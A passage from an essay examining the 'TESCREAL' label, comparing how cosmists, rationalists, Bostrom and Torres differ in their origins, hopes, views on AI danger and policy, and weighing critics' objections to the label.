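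*Whose Safety?* (November 2026) offers a more specific reason for treating them as allies. It draws on Gebru and Torres to explain the roots of the AI safety movement, and argues that people in the bundle are still developing AGI despite their fear of an apocalypse, and that this fear "animates their quest to develop it first".

Fear of bad AGI has certainly driven some people to race to build a better one. Even after Yudkowsky came to see AGI as dangerous, his institute aimed to develop a safe one. But Yudkowsky, the most famous pessimist, now wants nobody to build a superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe. The fear of bad AGI better explains the position of Goertzel, an optimist who is less afraid of AGI than Yudkowsky but thinks well-meaning people should hurry because others may build something worse.

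### Who is a TESCREAList?

Critics have applied the TESCREAL label to people with very different views on AI. In May 2023, Yoshua Bengio warned about "rogue AI" and cited Bostrom. Gebru responded that Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself with the #TESCREAL bundle" (People of Color in Tech, 2023). Other critics called the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* a perfect example of TESCREAL thinking, although Andreessen wants faster AI progress and thinks delay will cause deaths.

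By 2026 Torres was often using "TESCREAL" for people who warn about AI. In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) suspected "TESCREAL folks" of coordinating to publicize Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. In November, *The Media Is Failing Us* criticized journalists for continuing to give a platform to Coxon, Bostrom, Nate Soares and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, a former friend of Torres.

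The term "TESCREAL" has also spread beyond the political left. In *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley's New Faith*, Sammons (2026) wrote in the Catholic magazine *Crisis* that many of the people driving the AI revolution follow a new religion that apes Catholicism.

Goertzel doesn't seem to have published a reply to Gebru and Torres. But *Mindplex*, the magazine linked to SingularityNET, published an interview with Torres titled *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* The interviewer, Sirius, asked whether many people accept the whole TESCREAL bundle, and planned to ask readers and veterans of transhumanism the same question.

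Goertzel accepts much less than the whole bundle. He is a cosmist and, in a relaxed way, a transhumanist. He disliked the Extropians' libertarian politics, rejected "Singularitarianism" as a name for his philosophy, and argued with Muehlhauser about the kind of rationality that LessWrong promotes. When he considers the harm of delaying AGI, he focuses on people now alive, where a longtermist would emphasize future generations. Two of the ideologies he fits least, rationalism and longtermism, are closely associated with the fear of AGI.

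### Three objections

In June 2024 Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, conceded that Gebru and Torres had noticed something real. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about almost everything to do with AI, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem very similar to a medieval peasant who had never heard of elections or free speech.

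Brennan complains that Torres rarely distinguishes what people believe from the assumptions behind the debates they take part in. An effective altruist may find the arguments about dangerous AI convincing without wanting to live forever or settle space. Brennan also thinks Torres and the longtermists disagree mostly about facts. Someone who thinks AI may drive us extinct within 30 years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change: "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it."

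The contrast between Goertzel and Yudkowsky supports Brennan's point about facts, since they have similar hopes for the cosmos but very different expectations of AGI. De Garis is a counterexample because he expects billions of deaths and still sides with the builders, which makes sense only because of his philosophy.

Brennan treats cosmism as a near-synonym of Extropianism and jokes that, without its C, TESCREAL could be rearranged to spell REALEST. Cosmists and Extropians hope for much the same future, but cosmists need not share the Extropians' faith in free markets. Even one defender of the TESCREAL label has called including cosmism a stretch.

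Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, went further in the December 2024 podcast episode *The Deep Lore of LightHaven, with Oliver Habryka*, where he said, "I've never in my life met a cosmist; apparently I'm great friends with them." If the head of the rationalists' main website has never knowingly met a cosmist, cosmism can't be an important identity among rationalists today. But his remark is poor evidence about where the community's ideas came from, because Yudkowsky, who started the website, had known Goertzel for about a decade by then, and a person can share the hopes in Goertzel's *Manifesto* without using the word "cosmist".

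The sociologist James Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh objected from the left in a June 2023 essay, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They accepted some criticism of Silicon Valley's elites but accused Gebru and Torres of reasoning like conspiracy theorists by linking advocates of different ideas to one another and then to racism and right-wing politics. They argued that each philosophy has a progressive wing, and that condemning them all would leave the left without a vision of the technological future. They were still making their case in November 2025, when Bungacast asked them in *Are We Living in Fast Times?* what was wrong with the acronym.

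Cosmism is a good example of the politics they have in mind. Goertzel leans left and wants many people to share control of AGI. Hughes's organization, IEET, which promotes progressive uses of technology, also had links with cosmism. IEET's *Transhumanism's Dark Side*, a critical commentary from 2012, observed that Prisco had embraced cosmism as a religion, as had more of the institute's leading figures than its author had realized.

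But the same example also supports Gebru and Torres. Hughes founded IEET with Bostrom in 2004, and it later republished Goertzel's attack on the "Scary Idea". One small institute connected transhumanists, cosmists and the most influential philosopher of existential risk. None of this was secret, and pointing it out is ordinary intellectual history. A critic who treats the connections as proof of a common plan is offering something more like a conspiracy theory. When people who fear AGI publicize a resignation together, for example, that is ordinary campaigning.

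### Torres's replies

In a list of frequently asked questions, Torres answered the charge of lumping everyone together. They denied ever claiming that everyone who identifies with one or more of the letters in the acronym is a TESCREAList. Torres would not count the effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare and have no interest in AGI or longtermism.

This answers part of Brennan's complaint, but it makes the label harder to apply to Bengio, who worries about AI and cites Bostrom but isn't known for wanting to fill the galaxy with digital minds. Applying the label to everyone who believes in the danger would include many scientists who reached that belief by studying AI. If the label also requires sharing such hopes, Gebru needed better evidence than a blog post and a citation.

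RNS also reported that Seth Lazar, a philosopher who studies AI, called the concept "highly polemical" and said it ignores strands in the history of AI that don't fit the narrative. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder". That is a reasonable answer to the complaint about tone, but it doesn't address the missing history. Many researchers worked on thinking machines because they found the problem interesting or expected useful products. An explanation of the AGI race has to account for how much these motives contributed.

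### Four ways to belong together

Much of the dispute arises because people can "belong together" in several ways. They may have come from the same groups, hope for the same distant future, agree about the danger of AI, or want the same policy. The table includes the four people the label is supposed to describe and adds Torres for comparison.

| | Origins | Hopes for the far future | Danger of AI | Policy |
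|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel | Extropians; a title at SIAI | Many kinds of mind across the cosmos, with humans free to stay human | Could kill everyone, but nobody has shown that this is likely | Build decentralized AGI soon |
| De Garis | His own work from 1989; later a friend of Goertzel | Artilects, with or without us | A war that kills billions, and perhaps extermination | Let humanity choose, though he sides with building |
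| Yudkowsky | Extropians; co-founded SIAI | Life from Earth filling the stars with "fun and wonder" | Extinction, if anyone builds superintelligence by current methods | Stop until researchers can make it safe |
| Bostrom | Extropians; co-founded the World Transhumanist Association | Vast numbers of worthwhile lives | A potentially major existential risk | Make safety the priority, perhaps with a short pause before full deployment |
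| Torres | Ten years in the movement | Humility, closeness to nature and lower birthrates | Continued progress in technology will almost certainly cause a global catastrophe | Stop AI research, perhaps permanently |

The TESCREAL bundle is reasonably accurate about origins, except that de Garis reached his main ideas by himself. But Torres comes from the same movement, so a shared origin can't be enough to make someone a TESCREAList.

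Cosmism and existential-risk thought are most alike in their hopes for the future. Goertzel, de Garis, Yudkowsky and Bostrom would all welcome a universe full of minds far greater than ours, and Torres would not. But de Garis could accept a universe without humans, while Yudkowsky thinks that losing even one human value could make the future worthless.

People outside the AI debate also share many of these hopes. In *Brief Comparison of Cosmism and Transfigurism*, Cannon (2010) compared each of Prisco and Goertzel's ten convictions with his own views as a Mormon transhumanist. He listed anarchists, atheists, Buddhists and Mormons among the people who sometimes call themselves transhumanists. Someone who shares the hopes in the *Manifesto* may therefore have little else in common with Goertzel.

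The people in the bundle disagree about the danger of AI. De Garis is closer to Yudkowsky than to his fellow cosmist Goertzel, because he and Yudkowsky both expect a catastrophe, though not the same one. Goertzel is the only one of the five who does not expect a catastrophe.

It also fails on policy, where Torres and Yudkowsky are on the same side. Brennan points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research and has called for people "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". In de Garis's vocabulary, Torres is a Terran, and so is Yudkowsky, at least for now.

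Torres has a good reply to this. Yudkowsky wants to stop development only until somebody works out how to build superintelligence safely. If researchers solved that problem, he would have little reason to keep opposing Goertzel, while Torres would still object to the world that both men hope for. Shared hopes can therefore predict what people would want if the danger disappeared. This makes the bundle more useful than Brennan allows, but governments have to decide what to do while the danger remains.

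### What the label can explain

The label "TESCREAList" covers both people who want to halt AGI, such as Yudkowsky, and people who want to accelerate it, such as Andreessen. If we learn that someone is a TESCREAList, we can guess that they have strong views about AGI, but not whether they favor building it.

Gebru and Torres could answer that they wanted to explain why so many powerful people are trying to build AGI, not to predict anyone's view of the risk. Shared hopes are more relevant to why people build AGI, because those who expect a machine to abolish death and settle the galaxy have an unusually strong motive to build it.

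Genovese, who studies Fedorov's influence in the West, argues that Fedorov's cosmist ideas motivate much of our "techno-capitalist present". But a similarity between Fedorov's ideas and a technology company's plans doesn't show that one led to the other. Brennan notes that many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the TESCREAL ideologies, and Globaia's digest also acknowledges that many are unaware of how close they are to these ideologies. Ideas can influence people who don't know their source, but showing that this happened would require tracing how the ideas passed from Fedorov or Goertzel to the people who run the companies.

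Profit is a simpler explanation for much of the race, since investors can seek it without caring whether minds ever reach another star. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, criticizes the "cult-like" belief that AGI will solve all of humanity's problems and that building it quickly is therefore a moral duty. She also shows how well that belief suits people selling shares. Elon Musk's SpaceX told investors that the industry was close to creating AGI or superintelligence, and after its shares went on sale in June 2026 the market valued it at more than $2 trillion.

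If cosmism were a major cause of the race, we might also expect avowed cosmists to be near the front of it. Goertzel has spent decades trying to build AGI and is still looking for investors, while companies whose leaders don't call themselves cosmists have the most capable models. Some of those leaders may have cosmist hopes under another name. Musk, for instance, called a longtermist book "a close match for my philosophy". But he also has a financial incentive to build AI, worth hundreds of billions of dollars.
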